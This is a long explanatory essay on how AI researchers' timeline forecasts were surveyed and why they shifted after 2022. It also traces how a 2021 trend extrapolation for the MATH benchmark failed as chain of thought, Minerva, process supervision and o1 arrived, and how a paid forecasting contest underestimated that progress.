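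Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much these choices matter. A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points, and some of the fits were poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that matched every answer exactly, the group's forecast hardly changed.

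The choice between mean and median mattered more. A few respondents who think HLMI is very unlikely for centuries can keep the mean below 80% or 90% for a long time, while the median isn't affected by how extreme their answers are. Adamczewski prefers the median, but says he has very little confidence that it is better. He also combined the answers about tasks and occupations. With these changes, the same survey gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

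The same set of answers can support 2047 or 2073, depending on decisions that most readers never hear about. Adamczewski would rather report a range and the amount of disagreement than a single date. For automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave chances from 1% to 60%.

Grace and colleagues analysed the 2022 and 2023 surveys in the same way, so the choice of method can't explain the thirteen-year shift between them. The method does matter when readers compare surveys by different teams. Zhang and colleagues combined their 2019 answers by a median method, and applying it to the 2016 answers changed the 2016 survey's forecast from 2061 to 2058.

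### How the wording changes the date

Surveyors assigned the different versions of each question at random, so any large difference between the answers must come from the question. These are the median answers from 2023, before any curve-fitting:

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 20 years | 30% |
| Machines can do every occupation | 70 years | 2% |

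Four separate groups of researchers produced the four figures. In the top row, one group was asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of having arrived and answered 20 years, while a similar group, asked how likely it was within 20 years, answered 30%. The second group's median reached 50% only at 40 years. After fitting and averaging, Grace and colleagues found the same twofold gap, with HLMI arriving in 17 years according to those asked about fixed probabilities and 34 years according to those asked about fixed years. The 2016 and 2019 surveys showed an effect in the same direction.

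The difference between tasks and occupations is larger still, and it has appeared in every round that included both questions.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast dates for occupations changed differently from those for tasks. They moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023, which left them only 20 years earlier than in 2016. Fewer researchers answer the question about occupations (774 in 2023, compared with 1,714 for tasks), so its dates are less stable. Adamczewski found that other writers report the dates for tasks, which are earlier, far more often.

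Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, a magazine essay about the surveys, thinks many respondents make up an answer on the spot. He compares them to the Americans in a 2010 poll who were more willing to let "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". Most of those people understood both words but had no settled opinion, so a slightly friendlier word could change their answer. A researcher who works on computer vision or robot arms may never have thought about when machines will do everything, and may be just as easily swayed.

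Many respondents probably did make up their answers on the spot, so neither 2047 nor 2116 can be taken as the field's considered opinion. But such answers still reflect how near AI feels to the people giving them, and that feeling changed. Forecasts under both question wordings moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. The fixed-years group, which gives later dates, put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for both groups combined in 2022.

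### Why the date moved after 2022

Forecasts barely changed between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, and the little evidence there is suggests they moved later. Most respondents in 2019 gave a date for an easier milestone than the one in 2016, so the date should have been earlier if opinions had not changed, but it was slightly later.

Zhang and colleagues also sent the original question to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. Of the 84 who replied, 49 gave answers that could be matched with their earlier ones. This group's date moved from 2062 to 2076. The shift was not statistically significant, and with so few people it could easily be chance. The result is still useful because it compares the same individuals, while the rest of the series compares one year's respondents with another's. The 49 had seen three years of progress, including GPT-2, which changed Lawrence Chan's mind, but as a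 group they did not move their dates earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel of experts, whose latest answers appear in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

The 2022 survey closed on 3 August. GPT-3 was two years old by then, and PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Minerva had all appeared that year, but the forecast date was the same as in 2019. The next survey opened in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers probably changed their forecasts because they could now use a capable model themselves. Papers about PaLM didn't have that effect, perhaps because Google didn't let outsiders try it and most of these researchers worked on something other than language.

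Grace and colleagues do not name a cause. In the same months, two open letters about the dangers of AI also attracted wide publicity and governments began to discuss regulation, so respondents may have been reacting partly to the change in mood. However, their median estimates of the chance that technological progress will speed up dramatically after HLMI arrives were the same in 2023 as in 2016, at 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. People carried away by general excitement would probably have raised those figures too.

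Inviting a different set of researchers probably doesn't explain the change in forecasts. The 2023 survey covered six venues instead of two, but respondents from the four new venues gave answers similar to the rest. The change is also very unlikely to be due to chance, at least among respondents asked about fixed probabilities, the group in which Grace and colleagues tested it (p = 0.0001).

In 2023, 60% of surveyed researchers said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working on it, compared with 56% in 2022 and 67% in 2016. These answers do not show a sudden speed-up in researchers' own areas. If their own work had not changed much, they were presumably reacting to results from elsewhere when they changed their forecasts, most likely results from language models.

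Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027, while the year for a 50% chance moved thirteen years earlier. Researchers thus cut the wait for a 10% chance from seven years to four, or by about 40%, and the wait for a 50% chance by nearly as large a percentage.

### Which tasks moved most

Forecasts of HLMI can't be checked yet, so the surveyors also ask about smaller milestones. In 2023 there were 39 of these, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, and each respondent estimated when four of them would become feasible. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could, within a year, build a system to do it if it chose to.

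Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average change of one year. The average is small partly because researchers already expected most of these tasks within about ten years, which left little room for a shift as large as HLMI's. Grace and colleagues ranked the tasks by how far their forecasts moved. The tasks near the top included writing a novel that makes the *New York Times* bestseller list, translating a newly discovered language, winning the Putnam competition (a mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates), writing simple Python programs from a description, and giving good answers to questions that have no agreed answer. Assembling Lego, folding laundry and playing the video game StarCraft were near the bottom. This pattern is consistent with researchers having spent the year watching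 language models.

Some of these tasks were not really in the future. The surveyors kept every task from 2016 on the list, whether or not they thought a machine had already done it, so that the surveys would stay comparable. Alexander went through the list in 2023 with the help of judges and recorded when AI first met each milestone. A selection shows what he found:

| Milestone | First met | Median forecast in 2016 | Median forecast in 2022 |
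|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2020 or 2021 | 2025 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
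| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Win at the Putnam competition | not by 2023 | 2051 | 2027 |

AI had met the first three milestones before anyone answered the 2022 survey. Respondents still expected to wait three to five years for them.

### Alexander's criticism

The 2016 respondents impressed Alexander. By his count, six milestones came earlier than their median date and six came later or were overdue, which is the balance to expect from unbiased forecasters. They were badly wrong only about the mobile game Angry Birds. They had been 90% sure AI would beat the best human players by 2023, and it hadn't.

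The 2022 respondents did much worse. Nine milestones had been met by the time Alexander wrote, all of them earlier than the respondents' median date. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being met so soon.

Asking a trick question explains little of the respondents' error. People who see a task on a list of future milestones will assume it is harder than it sounds, and may doubt their own knowledge. Alexander tested whether this explained the error by looking at five other milestones that, according to his judges, ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years, and they were no better at dating them than the milestones already met.

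He suspects that the 2016 forecasts succeeded partly by luck. He thinks many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task: about three for something easy, five to ten for something harder, and fifty for something very hard. If they give the same numbers every time, they will be right in one year and wrong in another. A person who always says "six years" would have predicted 2022 when asked in 2016, and looked very perceptive once ChatGPT appeared, but would have predicted 2028 when asked in 2022.

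Comparing the two surveys, which were six years apart, provides a check on this. Someone with a particular date in mind would give the same date in both surveys unless they had learned something new, while someone who always says a milestone is the same number of years away would give a date six years later in the second survey. The predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two. Grace and colleagues likewise found that 15 of the 18 tasks they could compare with 2016 had later dates in the newer surveys, and three had earlier ones.

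The 2016 forecasts deserve more credit than this suggests. Readers who believed them would have had roughly the right expectations for the next seven years, unlike most other people. Alexander's explanation also fits some questions better than others. Between 2016 and 2022, respondents moved their forecasts 24 years earlier for the Putnam competition and 29 years earlier for proving publishable theorems, so they were clearly responding to something in mathematics. The HLMI forecast doesn't fit his explanation either, since it stayed near 2060 for six years instead of drifting later.

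The case against the 2022 forecasts is stronger, although the grading involves judgement. Alexander counts transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video as achieved when he grades the 2016 forecasts, but not when he grades the 2022 ones. If he had counted them both times, the 2022 respondents would have had eleven misses instead of nine.

The researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would reach the milestones. The correlation between the predicted and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. In 2022, they again expected AI to reach the Angry Birds milestone first.

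### What researchers believed about scaling

None of these surveys asked researchers how they thought human-level AI would be built, but a separate survey came closer. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Only 17% agreed that existing techniques, given the data and computing power that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field.

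Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess what share of the field would agree. The typical guess was 47%, which was much too high, since most respondents doubted that scaling would be enough. The believers were probably more visible because they worked at well-known companies and wrote widely debated essays. Public discussion in 2022 therefore made the field seem far more optimistic about scaling than it was. The low level of actual agreement also helps to explain why the HLMI date had not moved by that summer. GPT-3 and PaLM were much less striking evidence to researchers who expected scaling to stop working than to those who thought it might be enough.

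Many researchers still doubted scaling after three more years of progress. In a survey for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The two results don't show a trend, because solving language problems is an easier goal than AGI and the respondents came from different groups.

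Researchers could move their dates much earlier while most of them still doubted the method behind the progress, because a person can expect a missing idea to turn up soon, especially when so much money and talent is devoted to finding it. A small poll from October 2026 suggests that some do. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, describes answers from 103 researchers. Of these, 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have said both.

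## How an extrapolation for mathematical reasoning failed

In mathematics, doubts about scaling were based on measurements. Hendrycks and colleagues published the MATH benchmark in 2021 and measured how scores rose as models grew. They extended the trend and concluded that a model would need an impossibly large number of parameters to solve even 40% of the problems. In June 2022, Google announced a model that solved 50.3% of them.

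### The line from 2021

The researchers trained GPT-2 models of four sizes, first on a large collection of mathematics exercises and then on the 7,500 MATH problems outside the test set.

| Parameters | 0.1 billion | 0.3 billion | 0.7 billion | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 5.4% | 6.2% | 6.4% | 6.9% |

The largest model had 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, or about 1.18 factors of ten, and scored 1.5 points more. That is roughly 1.3 points (more exactly 1.275) for every tenfold increase in size. Getting from 6.9% to 40%, the score of the student who disliked mathematics, takes another 33.1 points:

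33.1 / 1.275 ≈ 26 factors of ten

(1.5 × 10⁹) × 10²⁶ ≈ 10³⁵ parameters

Hendrycks and colleagues give the same figure and call it impractical. GPT-3, by comparison, had fewer than 10¹² parameters. Extending the line to a model with 540 billion parameters gives a predicted score of about 10%.

An obvious objection is that the forecast extended a trend over 26 factors of ten from data covering little more than one. The shape of the curve also matters, because scores near zero often rise slowly at first. A forecaster can allow for this by fitting the straight line to the logarithm of the odds (right answers divided by wrong ones) instead of the score itself. This cuts the number of parameters required from 10³⁵ to about 10¹⁹, but it still predicts a score of only about 12% at 540 billion parameters, so a better choice of curve would hardly have helped.

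The paper's results suggested that the right training text could replace a great deal of model size. The extra exercises came from Khan Academy, a teaching website, and from programs that generated about 5 million problems. After training on them, the smallest GPT-2 did about as well on MATH as a version of GPT-3 that was 130 times larger but had been trained without the exercises. The result reflects how little size was helping as much as how good the exercises were, since a 130-fold increase in size adds less than three points on the researchers' own trend line.

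Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether writing out its working helps a model, and found that it lowered the largest GPT-2's score from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suggested that an early mistake throws off everything the model writes after it. Even when they gave a GPT-2 model a correct solution with only the final answer missing, it found the answer only about 40% of the time, so its own faulty working was unlikely to help much.

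"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" suggested that written solutions might raise scores once models stopped confusing themselves, and said that large gains on MATH would need "new algorithmic advancements". Both remarks held up well. But a reader could easily have taken the second to mean that progress was many years away, and the advances that came next were surprisingly simple.

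### Chain-of-thought prompting

In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues tried written-out working on much larger models in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight solved word problems into the prompt, each with its reasoning written out before the answer, and left the models themselves unchanged.

In one test problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. With ordinary examples in the prompt, the model answered 27. With worked examples, it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered correctly.

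The effect depended heavily on size. Chain of thought lowered the scores of most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which wrote fluent but illogical solutions, and clear gains appeared only at around 100 billion. On GSM8K, the set of primary-school word problems, it more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, list PaLM's scores on this test with written-out steps:

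| PaLM's parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on GSM8K | 4.1% | 33.0% | 56.5% |

Writing out a solution step by step can harm a small model and help a large one. Suppose a model gets 7% of answers right when it answers at once, and a written solution takes eight steps. If the model gets each step right 70% of the time, the whole solution is right only 6% of the time (0.7⁸), slightly worse than answering at once. At 90% per step, the figure is 43%. These numbers are invented, but they fit both the drop that Hendrycks and colleagues saw in GPT-2 and the gains a year later.

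Wei and colleagues also tested why the steps help. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a longer answer gives it more calculation. To test whether the extra calculation alone explained the improvement, they had models write a row of dots before the answer, and the scores were about the same as without any working. Asking for the reasoning after the answer didn't help either, so the worked examples were not just reminding the models of relevant facts. Asking for only an equation helped with problems of one or two steps, but not much with GSM8K. The models apparently needed to write out the intermediate results in words and then use them.

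The researchers read 45 of the mistakes that the 62-billion-parameter PaLM made. Of these, 20 came from misunderstanding the question and 18 from leaving out a step. The largest PaLM corrected a substantial share of both kinds. For instance, when asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire, the smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The larger one converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8.

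Wei and colleagues concluded that a model's score from ordinary prompting is only a lower bound on what it can do, because someone may find a better way to prompt it. Forecasters could have applied this to the 2021 GPT-3 scores on MATH, which all came without written-out steps.

### How Minerva reached 50%

Google's Minerva model broke the trend. Lewkowycz and colleagues built it in three sizes from PaLM, and their results can be used to estimate how much each factor contributed.

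The researchers first tested PaLM without further training. They gave it four MATH problems with worked solutions, then a new problem to solve. The largest PaLM scored 8.8%, close to the 10% that the 2021 trend line predicts for its size. The match is partly luck, since the line comes from models fine-tuned on MATH and overestimates the two smaller PaLMs. Still, PaLM's score alone would not have suggested that the trend had broken.

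Next they trained PaLM further, still by predicting the next token, on a collection of mathematical web pages and scientific papers totaling 38.5 billion tokens. They took care to keep the formulas intact when they extracted text from the web pages. The largest model was trained on 26 billion tokens in this stage. By the usual formula, that took about 8 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a quarter of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The extra training raised the score to 33.6%.

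Finally, they had the model write 64 solutions to each problem, with some randomness so that the solutions differed, and took the most common final answer as its answer. This is called majority voting. There are many ways to get a problem wrong but usually only one right answer, so the votes for wrong answers tend to be spread out. Even if only 30% of the solutions reach the right answer, it can win as long as no single wrong answer comes up as often. The score rose to 50.3%.

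| | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% | 4 |
| With mathematical training (Minerva) | 14.1% | 27.6% | 33.6% | 11 |
| With majority voting as well | 25.4% | 43.4% | 50.3% | 14 |

For the largest model, mathematical training added 24.8 points and voting added 16.7. All three rows give results with chain of thought, so the table can't show how much chain of thought contributed on MATH. The gains on GSM8K suggest that it contributed a lot.

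The last column, calculated from the smallest and largest models, shows why the 2021 extrapolation failed. Hendrycks and colleagues had measured a gain of 1.3 points per tenfold increase in size and treated it as a general relationship between model size and mathematical performance, but it depended on how the models were trained and tested. When Google's researchers changed the method, the same increase in size produced a gain about ten times as large.

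A high score could also mean that Minerva had seen the answers before. To check, Lewkowycz and colleagues searched the mathematical web pages for the 100 problems on which the 62-billion-parameter model's votes agreed most, and found none of them. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved, and it did about as well on the new versions. Removing solutions that closely resembled the official ones hardly affected the score. This is good evidence against simple memorisation, though 20 altered problems is a small sample.

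They also checked the reasoning behind the 62-billion-parameter model's correct answers in a sample of 100 problems. They estimated that it was faulty or incomplete in about 8% of correct answers overall and 30% at the hardest level. A score that counted only correct answers with sound reasoning would therefore be somewhat below the published one, but still far above 10%.

### Did scaling produce reasoning?

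Model size alone accounts for only a small part of Minerva's improvement over PaLM, although people often cite Minerva as proof that larger models learn to reason. In the table, the score rose by 48.8 points, from 1.5% for the smallest PaLM to 50.3% for the largest Minerva with voting. Increasing size alone added 7.3 points, bringing the largest PaLM to 8.8%. Better methods alone added 23.9 points, bringing the smallest Minerva with voting to 25.4%. The remaining 17.6 points appeared only when Google combined the two.

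So the claim is wrong if it means that making models larger was enough. PaLM had 360 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2 in the 2021 tests but scored only two points higher. Even without voting, the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM with about a sixtieth of the parameters. When Lewkowycz and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest PaLM on MATH, much as Hendrycks and colleagues had done with GPT-3, it reached only 5.6%, similar to the earlier results.

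Better methods would not have been enough without larger models either. With the same methods, the largest Minerva scored twice as high as the smallest, although it was trained on much less of the mathematical text. Lewkowycz and colleagues compared the two smaller Minervas on problems where each model gave one answer clearly more often than any other and only one model was right. The 62-billion-parameter model was right on 201 of these problems and the 8-billion-parameter model on 15. Of the smaller model's 201 errors, 82 were faulty reasoning and 70 were faulty calculation, so size improved both.

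The 17.6-point figure depends on measuring progress in percentage points, which makes any gain from a score near zero look small. Measured in odds, the combination did slightly worse than the separate effects would suggest. The chain-of-thought results are better evidence that size and method interact, because the same method lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones, and that difference in direction would appear on any scale.

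This also explains why the surprise was so large. In 2021, researchers could test written-out steps only on models too unreliable to benefit from them, or pay to run GPT-3 and find that it scored 5%. Each experiment was sound, but the results were discouraging. Researchers would have had to try several changes at once to foresee the improvement.

### Recognising a correct solution

When the 62-billion-parameter Minerva wrote 256 solutions to each problem, at least one had the right final answer for 84.5% of problems. Majority voting picked the right answer for only 43.4%. Some of the difference was luck, but Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the model found a properly reasoned solution to more than 68% of the problems. Reliably recognising those solutions would have raised the score by about 25 points, even if the model wrote no better ones.

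In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) set out to build one at OpenAI. They gave GPT-4 some further mathematical training and had it write 1,860 solutions to each problem. A second model, called a reward model, scored the solutions, and they kept the highest-scoring one.

OpenAI compared two ways of training the reward model. In outcome supervision, the model learns from whether each solution reached the right final answer, which a program can check. In process supervision, it learns from people who mark each step as good, bad or neutral, up to the first mistake. OpenAI collected about 800,000 of these marks on 75,000 solutions. A reward model trained this way estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution.

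Outcome supervision did only slightly better than majority voting. Process supervision did much better and solved 78.2% of the 500 problems that remained after the researchers used most of the MATH test set for training. One problem was to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. GPT-4 solved it in about one attempt in a thousand, so only about two of its 1,860 solutions would have been correct. Majority voting could not have picked such a rare answer, but the reward model ranked a correct solution first.

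Lightman and colleagues couldn't rule out that GPT-4 had seen some MATH problems in training, because people discuss them online. So they also tested their methods on 234 questions from exams too recent to have been in the training text. With 100 solutions per question, process supervision got 72.9% right, outcome supervision 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. This showed that the advantage of process supervision didn't depend on GPT-4 having seen the problems. The reward model still made mistakes, such as rating as correct a solution about two people exchanging coloured balls that had counted only half of the favourable cases.

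The reward model only chose among solutions that GPT-4 had already written. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning, which would have used the scores to train GPT-4 itself, and called it a natural next step.

### o1 and o3

OpenAI took that step with o1, which it presented in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes training the model by reinforcement learning to use its chain of thought productively. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make whatever it did in successful attempts more likely. OpenAI reports that o1 learned through this training to notice and correct mistakes, split difficult steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the first one failed.

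| | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, one solution per problem | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| AIME 2024, one solution per problem | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |

AIME is a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school students in the United States. The figures come from OpenAI, which let o1 think for as long as its settings allowed. With only one solution per problem, o1 still scored much higher on MATH than GPT-4 had when a reward model chose from 1,860 solutions to each problem.

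A model that can correct its mistakes avoids most of the snowballing that Hendrycks and colleagues described. If a solution has 50 steps with a 5% chance of error at each, a model that can't recover from an error finishes correctly 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). If it corrects four out of five errors, the effective error rate falls to 1% and the chance of success rises to 61%. Longer reasoning then becomes useful, whereas it had only given GPT-2 more chances to make mistakes.

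OpenAI has not published exactly how o1 works. *o1 a technical primer*, an outside reconstruction, argues that the model has learned to search for solutions within its own chain of thought, without a separate search program. In *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, members of the team discuss how o1 backtracks, which fits this account. Lightman had by then moved from checking GPT-4's steps to working on o1.

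OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy on AIME rises smoothly with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the logarithm of the compute used for reasoning about each problem. These gains also come from scaling, but the 2021 line had only the number of parameters on its horizontal axis, so a forecaster could have extended it correctly and still failed to predict o1's performance.

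OpenAI announced o3 three months later, and the gap between its two ARC scores shows how much extra computation can improve a model's results. Chollet's explanation of o3 fits the reconstruction of o1 if the model searches within the text it generates.

### Mathematics in 2026

MATH can no longer measure progress. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the best models scored too high on it for their results to distinguish them. OpenAI has since withdrawn o1-preview and o1-mini from its service for developers and marked o1 for retirement.

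Models soon did well in harder competitions too. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* combines AIME with similar contests. A year earlier, models had been able to solve only the easiest problems in these contests, but by mid-2025 two models had reached 85% and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, had scored 88%. That summer, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

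In a post quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, OpenAI's Alexander Wei compares the benchmarks by how long one problem takes a very good human solver:

| GSM8K | MATH | AIME | IMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 minutes | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 100 minutes |

Models went from struggling with one-minute problems in 2021 to solving 100-minute problems in 2025. The Olympiad also requires complete proofs, so guessing the correct final answer earns few points.

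Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* is more cautious about that result. Five of the six problems that year were easy or medium by Olympiad standards, and the sixth was exceptionally hard. Epoch AI argues that solving the easier ones showed better reliability rather than a new kind of ability. That may be right, but better reliability also accounts for most of Minerva's improvement over GPT-2.

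Newer tests use problems that mathematicians supply from their own fields. Scientific American called one of these, First Proof, the toughest mathematics test yet for AI, and described the participating systems' results as mixed. In another headline, the magazine reported that mathematicians are struggling to predict their own future as AI keeps improving.

First Proof also shows that progress is becoming harder to measure. A program can mark answers to MATH, but the organisers of First Proof had to pay experts to read the answers during a two-day review at Harvard. One participant described the grading as painful and thankless, and anyone who wants to forecast scores at this level will first have to find people willing to do it.

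## Scored forecasts of benchmark results

MATH is easy to mark, so anyone can later check the accuracy of predicted scores. In August 2021, Steinhardt, whose group at Berkeley had released the benchmark, paid for forecasts of how quickly models would improve on MATH and three other tests. He compared the forecasts with the results in 2022 and 2023.

### The 2021 contest

Steinhardt held the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Participants predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on each benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Besides MATH and MMLU, he chose two tests of computer vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a model recognises what is happening in short video clips. The other uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things like cats and trucks. Researchers make tiny changes to the photographs to try to fool the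 model, and the score is the share it still classifies correctly.

Each benchmark had a prize fund of $5,000, with more money for the later dates, and 60 to 70 people took part. They entered a full probability distribution for each date, so Steinhardt could check their uncertainty as well as their best guess. Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters can expect to earn most by stating what they really believe. One such rule, for yes-or-no questions, penalises a forecaster by the square of the error. Saying 70% costs 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who truly believes the chance is 70% can therefore expect these average penalties:

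| Stated probability | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Hedging and exaggerating both cost money. Rules for whole distributions follow the same principle.

The crowd's central forecasts for June 2022 compare with the results as follows:

| Benchmark | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
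| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 with altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Models improved more slowly than the crowd expected on only one test, the altered photographs. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that models' capabilities were improving faster than their reliability. A gap of under four points on one benchmark is weak evidence for that conclusion.

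The crowd's 90% intervals contained the results on both vision tests but not those on MATH and MMLU. If the forecasters had been well calibrated and the four results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. The two misses were not fully independent, since better training of language models contributed to both. But the miss on MATH was extreme. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, the forecasters had thought even a score above 20% extremely unlikely.

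The crowd had also forecast MATH scores of about 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so Minerva reached the 2025 level three years early. The crowd put most of its probability for 2025 between 40% and 60%. OpenAI reported a score of 94.8% for o1 nine months before that forecast came due.

### What researchers expected in 2021

Steinhardt thinks most machine learning researchers would have done worse than the crowd. He couldn't check this directly because researchers rarely record forecasts. Planned Obsolescence looked for other forecasts made in advance and found none.

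His best evidence is his own reaction to first seeing the crowd's forecasts. He wrote that 52% by 2025 seemed "wild" to him, and that he wasn't sure the top of his own range would have reached 50%. He assumed the forecasters were right and raised his expectations. He believed he expected somewhat faster progress than the typical researcher, and some of his students thought the difference was large. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the benchmark was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model.

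This is weak evidence about the whole field, because Steinhardt never gave his own number for 2022 and judged his colleagues' opinions from informal conversations. Still, it is consistent with the pessimistic extrapolation that Hendrycks and colleagues published that year.

Some experienced forecasters were also more cautious than the crowd. Eli Lifland, who took part in the contest and published his forecasts, predicted less progress on both language benchmarks and thought Steinhardt deferred too much to the crowd. Steinhardt's forecasts would have been more accurate if he had predicted more progress than the crowd did.

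### Objections to the contest

The forecasters may not have tried very hard, because a $5,000 fund shared among more than 60 people over four dates comes to about $20 per person for each forecast. They may also have lacked the right skills, since professional forecasters mostly work on geopolitics.

Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution participants could enter. Lifland objected to this in 2021, before anyone knew the results, and wrote that all his forecasts should have had much longer tails. A forecaster might have been unable to give a sudden leap a 10% chance, for example, and the crowd's intervals would then overstate the forecasters' confidence.

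Lifland later estimated how much the interface's limit had affected his forecasts. He gave a 40% chance that a freer interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the actual result, 50.3%, would still have been above his 95th percentile. The limit may therefore explain his miss on MMLU, but not much of his larger miss on MATH.

Steinhardt had another forecast that avoided most of these problems. He had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. They used software that allowed a distribution of any shape. Minerva's score in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, which means they had given only about a one-in-four chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher.

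Google published Minerva's 50.3% result on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due. Steinhardt heard that this was a coincidence. If Google had waited one more day, the record would still have been about 7%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. But Minerva would then have counted towards the June 2023 forecast, which was originally about 21%, so a delay would only have moved the crowd's large underestimate to the following year. A score for a single date is therefore weak evidence of whether forecasters have the general pace right.

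Forecasters could perhaps have seen that a large jump was possible by looking at other benchmarks. A reader of Steinhardt's results pointed to LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. The best score on it had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. Few people had tried many methods on MATH by 2021, so low scores were weak evidence that the problems were too hard for models. The reader thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was a judgment made in hindsight.

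Forecasters also had little reason in 2021 to think that they were usually too cautious about AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. The analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress.

### Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023

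In July 2022, Steinhardt made his own forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores by the following June. He and his research group spent an hour on them, and he explained the reasoning in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*.

For MATH, he began with the trend. By his estimate, the record had been rising by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021. On other benchmarks, progress often slows after a big early jump, so he assumed 60% of that pace:

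50.3 + (12 × 2.9 × 0.6) ≈ 71%

He then listed ways to improve on Minerva. The most promising was a better method than majority voting for choosing among the model's solutions. He also considered further mathematical training, better chain of thought, and a model with the balance of size and training text found to be best in the Chinchilla research. If a large company made a serious attempt, he expected these together to add about 21 points, which again gives 71%.

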